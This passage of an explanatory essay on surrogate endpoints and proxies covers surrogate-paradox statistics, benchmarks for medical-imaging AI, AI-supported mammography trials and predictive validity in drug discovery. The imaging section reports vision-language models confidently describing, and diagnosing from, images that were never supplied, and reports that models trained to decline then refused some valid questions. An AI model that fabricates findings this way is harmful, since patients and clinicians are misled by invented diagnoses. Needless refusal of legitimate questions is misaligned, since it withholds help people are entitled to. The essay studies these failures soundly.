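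This requires three assumptions. The experiment must have assigned people to the program at random, or the economists must be able to adjust for every relevant difference between the groups. The short-term outcomes together must capture the program's whole long-term effect, which is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of surrogates. The relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the experiment.

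Using several surrogates makes the second assumption more believable, because one measure can pick up an effect that another misses. Suppose a program places people in temporary jobs. Employment after a year would rise, but most people in the old records who were employed after a year had permanent jobs, so a model based on employment alone would overestimate the program's effect. Adding the type of contract could correct this. Background characteristics can also help. In the earlier example with two kinds of patient, an index that included each patient's kind would give the right answer, −0.34. But an economist who doesn't know the distinction matters has no reason to record it.

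### Ruling out the paradox

Some statisticians have looked for conditions under which a treatment that improves the surrogate cannot make the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) derives one for outcomes that either happen or don't. The surrogate's effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold, not just be positive. Researchers can calculate this threshold from the surrogate results of the new trial and earlier data on patients who had the standard treatment.

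They discuss a made-up version of the heart drug case. In 70 percent of patients, the drug raises the chance of suppressing the extra beats from 2 to 99 percent, but suppression hardly affects survival. In the other 30 percent, the drug lowers the chance of suppression from 98 to 79 percent, and almost nobody survives without it. Overall, the drug increases suppression by 62 percentage points, and suppression increases survival by 30 points, but the drug reduces survival by 5 points. With these numbers, the test's threshold is 37 points. Suppression's actual effect on survival is below that, so a researcher who applied the test would correctly refuse to rule out harm.

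In its basic form, the test assumes that the drug affects survival only through the surrogate. It also requires an estimate of how much the surrogate affects survival, which is hard to get because of confounding. If the condition fails, the data are compatible with harm, but the drug may still be fine.

No patient both takes and doesn't take a drug, so nobody can observe whether the people whose surrogate the drug improved are the people whose outcome it improved. Earlier methods filled this gap with a convenient assumption. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, instead consider a range of ways in which the two effects could be linked, and rescale the surrogate to perform as well as possible in the worst of them. If the data can't rule out that the surrogate misrepresents the direction of the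 drug's effect on the outcome, the rescaled surrogate shrinks towards zero, which amounts to advice to ignore it. It did so in their simulations, but the method lost some accuracy when the surrogate was good.

They illustrate the method with kidney disease, using the change in kidney function over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years. This is an easy case because the surrogate is almost the outcome itself, measured six months sooner. Two-year kidney function is also a surrogate for kidney failure, the outcome patients fear. To apply the results to a new population, researchers must assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond to the treatment in the same way. A drug with a new mechanism has no earlier outcome data to start from.

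## Medical imaging: agreement with labels, detection and patient outcomes

Software that reads medical images is supposed to help patients, but developers usually begin by comparing its output with the labels in a dataset. Later they may compare it with radiologists' judgements or biopsy results. In a screening program, researchers can count the cancers the software helps to find, then the cancers that appear between screening rounds, and eventually deaths. Each measure is closer to what patients care about than the last, and most take longer to collect.

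### Labels taken from radiology reports

Training an image model may take hundreds of thousands of labelled X-rays, more than most developers could pay radiologists to label, so many chest X-ray datasets take their labels from the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care. Software searches each report for phrases such as "no sign of pneumonia" and records each finding as present or absent. The label depends on what the radiologist noticed, whether they thought it worth mentioning and whether the software interpreted the sentence correctly. A radiologist checking the position of a feeding tube may not mention an old rib fracture, and the dataset may then record no fracture.

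A model can also match the labels without recognising disease. Hospitals use different machines and put different markers at the edge of the image, and some see far sicker patients than others. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30 percent of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 2 percent do. A model that responds only to the marker could give every patient from the first hospital a high score and every patient from the second a low one. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. This model's AUC would be 0.76 on the whole dataset but 0.5 within either hospital. Testing it on held-back images pooled from the same two hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing it on each hospital separately would.

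Real models have learned shortcuts like this. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier classifiers could pick up scanner artefacts, features correlated with race, and signals from how an image was taken that correlated with disease prevalence. Vision-language models have another shortcut because they receive a written question with the image, and the question itself may give away the answer.

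### A top score without any images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can answer questions about X-rays without seeing them. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, some of them indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

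The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it probably hadn't seen the test questions in its original training. More likely, it learned regularities in the wording of the questions and answer options. The comparison was hardly fair to the radiologists, who hadn't practised on 100,000 similar questions, but the result matters regardless. A model that can't receive an X-ray can't read one, yet it still ranked first on the benchmark. It is a real counterpart of "N alone", the useless method that scored well on an artificial proxy earlier.

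The same team tested four leading models of late 2025 (two versions of Gemini, one of GPT and one of Claude) on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. The share ranged from 60 to 99 percent across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75 percent with images would keep two-thirds of its score by tossing a coin. MicroVQA is a better test because its microscopy questions have five options each. GPT-5.1 got 44 percent right without images and 61.5 percent with them, so it kept 71 percent of its score. If we subtract 20 points from each figure to account for guessing, it kept 57 percent. By Asadi and colleagues' counts, Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47 percent of its MicroVQA score.

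Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to the models with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time, which the researchers call the *mirage* effect. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, most models did this 90 to 100 percent of the time. When repeatedly asked for a diagnosis from medical images that were not attached, Gemini-3-Pro often reported urgent conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model might return an alarming diagnosis with no warning that the photograph was missing.

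GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Benchmark developers often use such guesses to find questions that don't need the image, so they will miss some. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, was filtered to remove those that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 without images.

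### Cleaning the benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Evaluators first test all the models being compared without images, and remove every question that at least one model answers correctly. They then compare the models with images on the remaining questions. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark and remove the questions it answers correctly. The table shows how three models' accuracy changed without this optional step.

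| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and that some flawed questions may remain. B-Clean also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. On a flawless benchmark with five options per question, three models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer on 49 percent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would remove all of those. The share of questions it removes therefore overstates how many contain clues. B-Clean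 also keeps the questions whose wording led every model to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing on the cleaned MicroVQA.

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapping places both times. Afterwards they were within about two points of each other on roughly 500 questions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini-3-Pro came first throughout. As with ImageNet, the flaws weakened claims about how good the models are more than claims about which is best.

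A less strict filter removes a much smaller share of questions. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a filter that drops a question only if models average at least two-thirds of the marks on it without the image. This filter and a second one, which drops questions that every model got right, together removed 30 percent of 386,324 questions from 43 benchmarks.

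### Later tests of the same problem

Other teams have since found the same behaviour. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1 percent of questions from ten fields. Having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the field.

They trace the problem to training. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the best possible model that ignores images falls short of the best possible model by

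I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures uncertainty about the answer. If the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 95 percent of the time, the uncertainty that an image could remove is at most 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Training then gives the model little reason to use the image. It also gives the model no example of what to do when the image is missing, since ordinary training data always include the right one.

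Ahmed and colleagues therefore added examples with blank or wrong images, where the correct response was to decline. The mirage rate on such inputs fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. But in four training runs of one model, the model also refused to answer about 4 to 25 percent of questions that came with the right image.

Removing textual clues from the questions may not be enough either. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activity and suggest that models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes behave internally as though an image were present. Removing the clues would address only the first behaviour. They have not tested this hypothesis by intervening on the models.

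One can also test a model by changing the image. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model was asked where a large mass came from. It answered "pituitary gland" whether it was given the right scan, an unrelated scan or a blank image. Lotfinia and colleagues changed images systematically, testing eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's. Some replacements had the opposite label, so a model that had answered correctly for the original should have changed its answer.

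Four of the eight systems used the image, but they changed only 48 to 60 percent of their correct answers when the patient was switched to one with the opposite label. They also changed 18 to 26 percent when the new patient had the same label and the answer should have stayed the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. A language model that received no images scored 55.3 percent overall, ahead of two multimodal systems. It scored 91.8 percent on one block of 452 questions, but the finding was present in every case in that block, so always answering yes would have scored 100 percent.

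### Agreement with experts and with biopsies

Lotfinia and colleagues also asked two radiologists to read a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 percent. When an experienced reader disagrees with a label, however, either the reader or the label may be wrong. Adding more readers would not settle which, because it would show only what radiologists tend to say.

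A biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is malignant, but doctors take biopsies only from patients who have something suspicious, so a cancer that nobody suspected has no biopsy result. This limits studies that test AI on old mammograms (breast X-rays) against the cancers doctors already know about. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations in which the AI had an AUC of 0.93. If the AI had read every examination first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, the program could have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. But the study would have counted a false alarm if the AI had flagged a cancer that the radiologists overlooked and that caused no symptoms during follow-up.

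Cancers found at screening are ones that human readers could find, so an AI that scores well on them may only be good at finding what radiologists already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, the share was nearly the same for both versions, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent.

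Still, many of the cancers that screening misses may not be visible on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists found nothing abnormal in 68.9 percent of cases, even in hindsight.

### Cancers found, and whether finding them helps

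Old mammograms can't show what radiologists would do with the AI's advice. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the software helped them find suspicious areas. The table combines detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026.

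| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, without increasing false alarms. But not every cancer is dangerous, so finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients.

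Some detected cancers would never have harmed the patient, because they grow too slowly or because she will die of something else first. Finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*. A biopsy can't rule it out, since the cells really are cancerous. The woman may then have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs she didn't need. Doctors can't tell afterwards which patients were overdiagnosed, because nearly everyone with a diagnosis is treated and nobody learns what would have happened without treatment.

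A more sensitive reader will find more dangerous cancers early and probably more harmless ones too. Counting detections can't separate the two. In MASAI, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 over the next two years. The remaining 1.2 might have turned up at the next screening or some years later, or they might never have caused trouble. (The true difference in interval cancers is uncertain, so this is only a rough account.)

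Sensitivity has the same weakness. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78 percent. Most of the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent therefore came from the extra detections, whether or not they were useful.

The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* panel argues that the extra cancers reflect real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this argument, since many of the cancers that doctors suspect of being harmless are still confined to the milk ducts. But we can't tell from the features of a small tumour at diagnosis, even one that hasn't spread, whether it is a dangerous cancer found early or a slow one that would have stayed small.

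To check for overdiagnosis, researchers can keep counting cancers in both groups over later screening rounds. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers detected in later rounds, and the control group's total should catch up. An excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis. Researchers can also look for a fall in advanced cancers. *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a study of high-risk women in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but didn't reduce the rate of advanced ones. Overdiagnosis could produce that pattern, but so could having too few advanced cancers in the study to detect a fall.

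The primary outcomes of England's EDITH trial, which began in November 2026, are how many cancers screening detects and how many women it calls back for further tests. The trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025). Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements: two people read the images, as now; one person reads them and AI then checks; or AI goes first and decides whether one or two people should read them. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000.

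The EDITH researchers will carry out the primary analysis before they have the data on interval cancers. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trial's launch, says that the health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. The primary analysis alone can't establish that. The secondary outcomes are better suited to the question because they include interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screening. If AI is finding dangerous cancers sooner, at least one of those numbers should fall.

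### Interval cancers

Interval cancers are a better endpoint than detections because harmless cancers rarely cause symptoms, so detecting more of them won't reduce the number of interval cancers. Interval cancers are also the most important cancers for screening to prevent. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women, tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis.

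MASAI used the interval cancer rate as its primary outcome. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. The investigators had set the margin at 20 percent, and AI-supported reading met this criterion because the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20.

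Gommers and colleagues could therefore conclude that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise interval cancers by more than about 18 percent, but not that it lowers them, because the confidence interval did not lie entirely below 1. The p-value was 0.41, which means if AI made no difference, about 41 percent of trials like this one would still show a gap at least this large.

Some accounts went further. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) states that AI "achieved a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers", and a radiologist quoted there calls this clinically relevant. Kristina Lång, who led the study, told the press that better early detection "leads to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers diagnosed in between screenings", according to ThePrint. The AI group did have fewer such cancers, but the trial's published abstract presents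 those counts as descriptive. The largest gap was in faster-growing types, with 43 cases in the AI group and 59 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The medical reference service epocrates was closer to the evidence, writing that AI-enabled single reading "may be a viable alternative to traditional double reading".

MASAI's investigators were more cautious earlier in the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (p = 0.052). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the investigators reported this only as evidence that detection had not declined.

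Non-inferiority is still valuable to a health service that is short of radiologists. If outcomes are about the same and reading takes 44 percent less work, AI is worth having even if it prevents no interval cancers. But the choice of margin is a judgement about how much risk the saved time justifies. A 20 percent rise would mean about 350 more interval cancers per million women screened.

ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, used AI to score the mammograms of women whom radiologists had already cleared and pick out those most likely to have a hidden cancer. The researchers then compared women who had an extra MRI scan with women who did not. In 2024 they could report only detections. ESMO's *AI based score as a selection tool for supplemental MRI* relays their finding that AI selection was about four times as efficient at finding cancers as the next best approaches. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based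 Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* notes that they left the primary outcomes to later follow-up.

Those outcomes appeared on 30 November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the endpoint was "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the rate was 26.1 per 1,000 without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Harmless cancers that MRI finds while they are small don't count towards this endpoint, so overdiagnosis can't easily explain the improvement. But only about twenty of the trial's 1,315 women had an early detection failure, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

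The trial is also stronger evidence for giving these women MRI than for the AI used to select them, because every participant had a high AI score and only the MRI was randomised. The researchers argue that AI selects women well by comparing their results with those of the Dutch DENSE trial, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 in DENSE, but the trials took place in different countries and followed different protocols. A direct test would randomise women to selection by AI or by breast density.

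### Deaths

None of these trials has shown an effect on deaths from breast cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes mammography as the only screening test shown to reduce these deaths, so the case for extra MRI depends on earlier endpoints.

Effects on deaths are hard to study because screening prevents few deaths relative to the number of women screened. British screening reaches about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to figures that Zhang cites, or about one death for every 1,600 women screened. If AI increased this benefit by 10 percent, there would be about three fewer deaths, spread over many years, among the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, and about 14 fewer in one arm of EDITH. Either difference would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

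Survival after diagnosis is quicker to measure but can mislead. Suppose a woman has a cancer that would cause symptoms at 65 and kill her at 70. If AI finds it at 62 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70, but her recorded survival rises from five years to eight. Overdiagnosis inflates survival statistics further by adding patients who were never going to die of the disease.

The best argument that AI will save lives relies on the older randomised trials showing that mammography saves lives. Those trials compared screening with no screening, so they didn't measure the benefit of finding the extra cancers that radiologists miss without AI. If many of these cancers are slow-growing, 29 percent more detections would increase the number of lives saved by far less than 29 percent. A drop in interval cancers would be better evidence, but researchers could use it to predict deaths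 only if they had the trial-level association described for surrogate endpoints. EDITH's researchers plan to follow women for four more years through the screening program and cancer registries, but their registered outcomes don't include deaths.

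## Drug discovery: assays, animal models and success in patients

Developers can test mammogram software on patients' images from the start, but drug developers have to discard nearly all their candidates before testing any in people, so they rely on proxies for years.

The search for a drug often begins with a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists run a *binding assay*, a laboratory test of whether a compound attaches to that protein. If a compound binds, they test it in living cells, and if it works there, in animals. A few candidates are then tested in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety and dose, phase II trials look for early signs of benefit, and phase III trials test the drug in much larger groups. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, from a newsletter run by the drug company insitro, puts the time from choosing a candidate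 to launch at about nine years.

Few researchers can wait nine years to learn whether a binding assay predicts success in patients, so they usually judge each stage of testing by the results of the next. The assay looks good if most of the compounds that bind also work in cells, even though a compound can do well in both tests and still not help patients.

### Multiplying the odds

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of this process. Each test gives every candidate a score, called the *decision variable*, and candidates that reach a *decision threshold* go on to the next stage. The *reference variable* is a later, more definitive measure, ultimately the regulator's approval. Candidates that reach the *reference threshold* count as good. Predictive validity is the correlation between the decision variable and the reference variable across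 all candidates, including those nobody will ever try in people.

In the earlier notation, the test is M, the next stage's result is P and the final reference variable stands for T. (Approval is itself an imperfect stand-in for benefit, since regulators approve many drugs on surrogate endpoints.)

Suppose a search starts with A good candidates and U bad ones. At each stage, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the remaining good candidates that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the remaining bad ones that pass. After three stages, the ratio of good candidates to bad ones is

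A/U × TPR₁/FPR₁ × TPR₂/FPR₂ × TPR₃/FPR₃

A hypothetical library of 8 good compounds and 800,000 bad ones goes through three stages of testing before human trials. Each stage passes half of the good compounds and 5 percent of the bad ones, so a good compound is 10 times as likely to pass as a bad one. The good compounds fall from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, while the bad ones fall from 800,000 to 40,000, 2,000 and 100. The odds that a compound is good improve a thousandfold, from 1:100,000 to 1:100.

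Suppose instead that the binding assay predicts how compounds will do in cells but has no relation to benefit in patients. It passes 5 percent of good and bad compounds alike, so its ratio is 1 and the total gain is only 100. The company still takes about a hundred compounds into trials, but there is now only about a one in ten chance that any of them is good. Nobody in the laboratory would notice, because the compounds that passed the assay would do well in the next test.

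The gain would be smaller still if the assay and the cell test shared an error, because bad compounds that passed one would tend to pass the other. If 25 percent of the bad compounds that passed the assay also passed the cell test, instead of 5 percent, the cell test's ratio would fall from 10 to 2 and the total gain to 20. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can even lower the share of good candidates among those selected, if it correlates strongly with the first test and only weakly with the final outcome. They conclude that agreement with other laboratory models isn't enough to make a model valid.

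### Why a correlation of 0.4 is so much better than 0.3

Good candidates are so rare that small differences in predictive validity have large effects. The table uses Scannell and Bosley's formula for a search in which one candidate in 100,000 is good and the scores follow a normal distribution. It shows the share of selected candidates that are good when the company takes only the top-scoring one in 10,000, 100,000 or a million.

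| Correlation with success in patients | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| 0.4 | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.65% |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5.5% |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many compounds, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as screening a hundred times as many.

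The reason is that the top scorers in a bigger library don't score much higher than those in a smaller one. The top one in 10,000 candidates average about 4 standard deviations above the mean on the test, and the top one in a million about 5. With a correlation of 0.3, only 0.3 of that extra standard deviation carries over to the outcome in patients, so the selected candidates rise from about 1.2 standard deviations above average to 1.5. Keeping the smaller library and increasing the correlation to 0.4 raises them to 1.6. A good candidate has to be nearly 4.3 standard deviations above average in patients, so most selected candidates fail either way.

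Adding more weak tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In an easier search where a tenth of candidates are good, Scannell and Bosley calculate that a single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for each good one found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 each require 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 each require 70. The candidates that pass the single test also include a higher share of good ones.

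Managers can easily overlook such differences. Everyone can see that a robot tests ten times as many compounds a day, but telling a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes hundreds of candidates with known outcomes. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues estimate in a 2022 follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, that this difference, applied to all the work before phase I, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering trials. Several of them work for or own shares in companies that sell research tools or advice to the industry, and the dollar figure, though not the underlying arithmetic, depends on their financial assumptions.

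### What if the distribution isn't normal?

The arithmetic depends on how the scores are distributed. When Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were sometimes identical, often similar and "sometimes predictably different".

Changing the scale of either measure makes no difference if the candidates stay in the same order. Chemists often measure binding strength on a logarithmic scale, for example, but the top one in 10,000 compounds would be the same on a linear scale. It does matter whether the candidates with the most extreme test scores also tend to have the most extreme results in patients, and under a normal distribution with a moderate correlation, they seldom do.

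Suppose instead that scores and outcomes follow a joint Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but has many more extreme cases. A candidate that is extreme on one measure is then often extreme on the other. With a correlation of 0.3, about 4.6 percent of the candidates scoring in the top one in 10,000 would be good. Increasing the correlation to 0.4 would raise this to only 5.4 percent, while screening ten times as many compounds would raise it to 22 percent.

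The distribution can also make screening less useful than expected from the table. A solubility test might correctly reject the half of a library that could never dissolve in the body but not help rank the rest. Using it would double the share of good candidates among the remaining compounds, and testing more compounds would not raise that share further.

So the advantage of a small gain in correlation holds if few compounds are so good that almost any test would pick them out, but it isn't a mathematical law. The history of antibiotics suggests that such compounds are often rare in drug discovery. Scannell and colleagues report that screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals in the 1930s were more productive than screens of around ten million compounds against isolated proteins in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The comparison is a little unfair to the later researchers, who were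 looking for drugs that earlier researchers had missed. But if testing ten million compounds had been enough to make up for a weak test, the later screens should have done much better.

### Good models put themselves out of work

The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as the tools improved. By the end of the 1990s, a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many compounds per year as at the start of the 1980s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. People call the fall in productivity "Eroom's law", reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the trend of improving computer chips.

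Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average predictive validity of the models in use has fallen because successful models tend to be retired. Good laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, for instance, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Once those drugs were cheap, companies had little reason to look for more, and the models fell out of use. Researchers go on using bad models because they don't lead to cures and the disease remains a problem. Average validity therefore falls even if nobody makes a bad decision.

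This explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody measured predictive validity over those sixty years, though the table shows that a modest fall in correlation could cancel a large gain in speed. New drugs also face tougher competition from older drugs than they did in 1950. Still, inventing a good model has sometimes transformed a field. Screening for drugs that directly attack the hepatitis C virus was impractical until researchers built "replicons", pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. These led to drugs that cure most patients.

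### How to assess a model before the trials are over

Companies can't easily measure predictive validity, because they test only a tiny fraction of candidates in people. They learn which of the compounds that passed later failed in people, but not which of the rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter because it seems to explain a great deal but mostly can't be measured directly.

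They recommend structured judgement instead, and would have experts consider four things about a laboratory or animal model:

- whether it reproduces the relevant biology of the human disease;
- whether researchers give the drug and measure its effects in a way that resembles the clinical trial;
- whether the experiments are well run, with enough animals and safeguards against bias;
- which diseases, patients and kinds of drug its predictions should hold for, which they call its *domain of validity*.

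For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that a specialist would need several weeks to adapt one such framework, then a week or two for each rodent model. They also want experts to give numbers. "A correlation of 0.7, with a 90 percent interval from 0.4 to 0.8" is more useful than "4 out of 5" because other people can check it and see how unsure the expert is.

When many drugs for a disease have already been through human trials, researchers can test the same drugs in the model and compare the results. This is the most direct evidence available, but the drugs with human results are mostly ones that passed earlier tests, so they vary less than the untested compounds the model will be used to screen.

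Cancer drug screening shows why the domain of validity matters. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it moved to 60 human cancer cell lines. The cells in these tests grew quickly. In patients, some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The screening succeeded in finding drugs that kill fast-growing cells. These drugs cured many childhood leukaemias and testicular cancers but did little for most people with advanced cancer.

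Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts how a cancer responds to such drugs, so a formal assessment might have warned them about the slow-growing cancers, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Scannell and colleagues see the same problem in later drugs that target single cancer-driving genes. Researchers often tested these drugs on genetically uniform cells, or on pieces of human tumour of 2 to 3 cubic millimetres grafted into mice. A small early tumour in a patient is about a thousand times larger, and advanced tumours contain many genetically different groups of cells, some of which can survive the drug.

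Such assessments seem to be rare. A review of 28 of the documents that companies give to doctors before phase I trials found that fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none discussed the alternatives. Part of the problem is financial, because a company can patent a new molecule and keep most of the profit, but competitors can soon copy what it learns from a better test.

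### A ligand is not a drug

Artificial intelligence makes it much cheaper to find molecules that bind to a protein, which chemists call *ligands*. Andreas Bender led a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, co-written with Scannell and others, on why this has so far had little visible effect on the number of useful drugs. Shaywitz (2026), another co-author, describes the article in *AI in Drug R&D*. Public databases contain more than a million ligands with known biological activity, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid acting on other proteins, be safe and help the patient.

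The gap between a million and a few thousand suggests that a shortage of ligands isn't what holds drug discovery back. It doesn't show that binding is a bad proxy, since nobody tried to turn most of those ligands into drugs. Shaywitz reports that when the team modelled equal improvements at different stages, better success rates in human trials helped most, especially around phase II. AI researchers have concentrated on much earlier stages, where training data are plentiful.

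Bender and colleagues also distinguish *model validation*, which checks a model's predictions against data, from *process validation*, which checks whether using the model leads to better decisions in a real project. Two models with the same overall score can be useful for different things. Suppose a library of 100,000 compounds contains 100 that are active. Model A ranks 50 of them at the very top and scatters the other 50 at random, while Model B scatters all 100 through the top half. Both have an AUC of about 0.75. If the company can test only 1,000 compounds, Model A will find about 50 active ones and Model B about 2. But if the company wants to discard the lower-ranked half of the library, Model A will lose about 25 active compounds and Model B none.

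How researchers split their data can also make a model look better than it is. Chemists usually make compounds in families, changing a few atoms at a time. Suppose every family has five members, and a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the compounds to test a model. The chance that all four relatives of a test compound are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. Nearly every test compound therefore has a close relative in the training data, and a model can score well by repeating the relative's result. In a real project, the model may be used on compounds unlike any in its training data.

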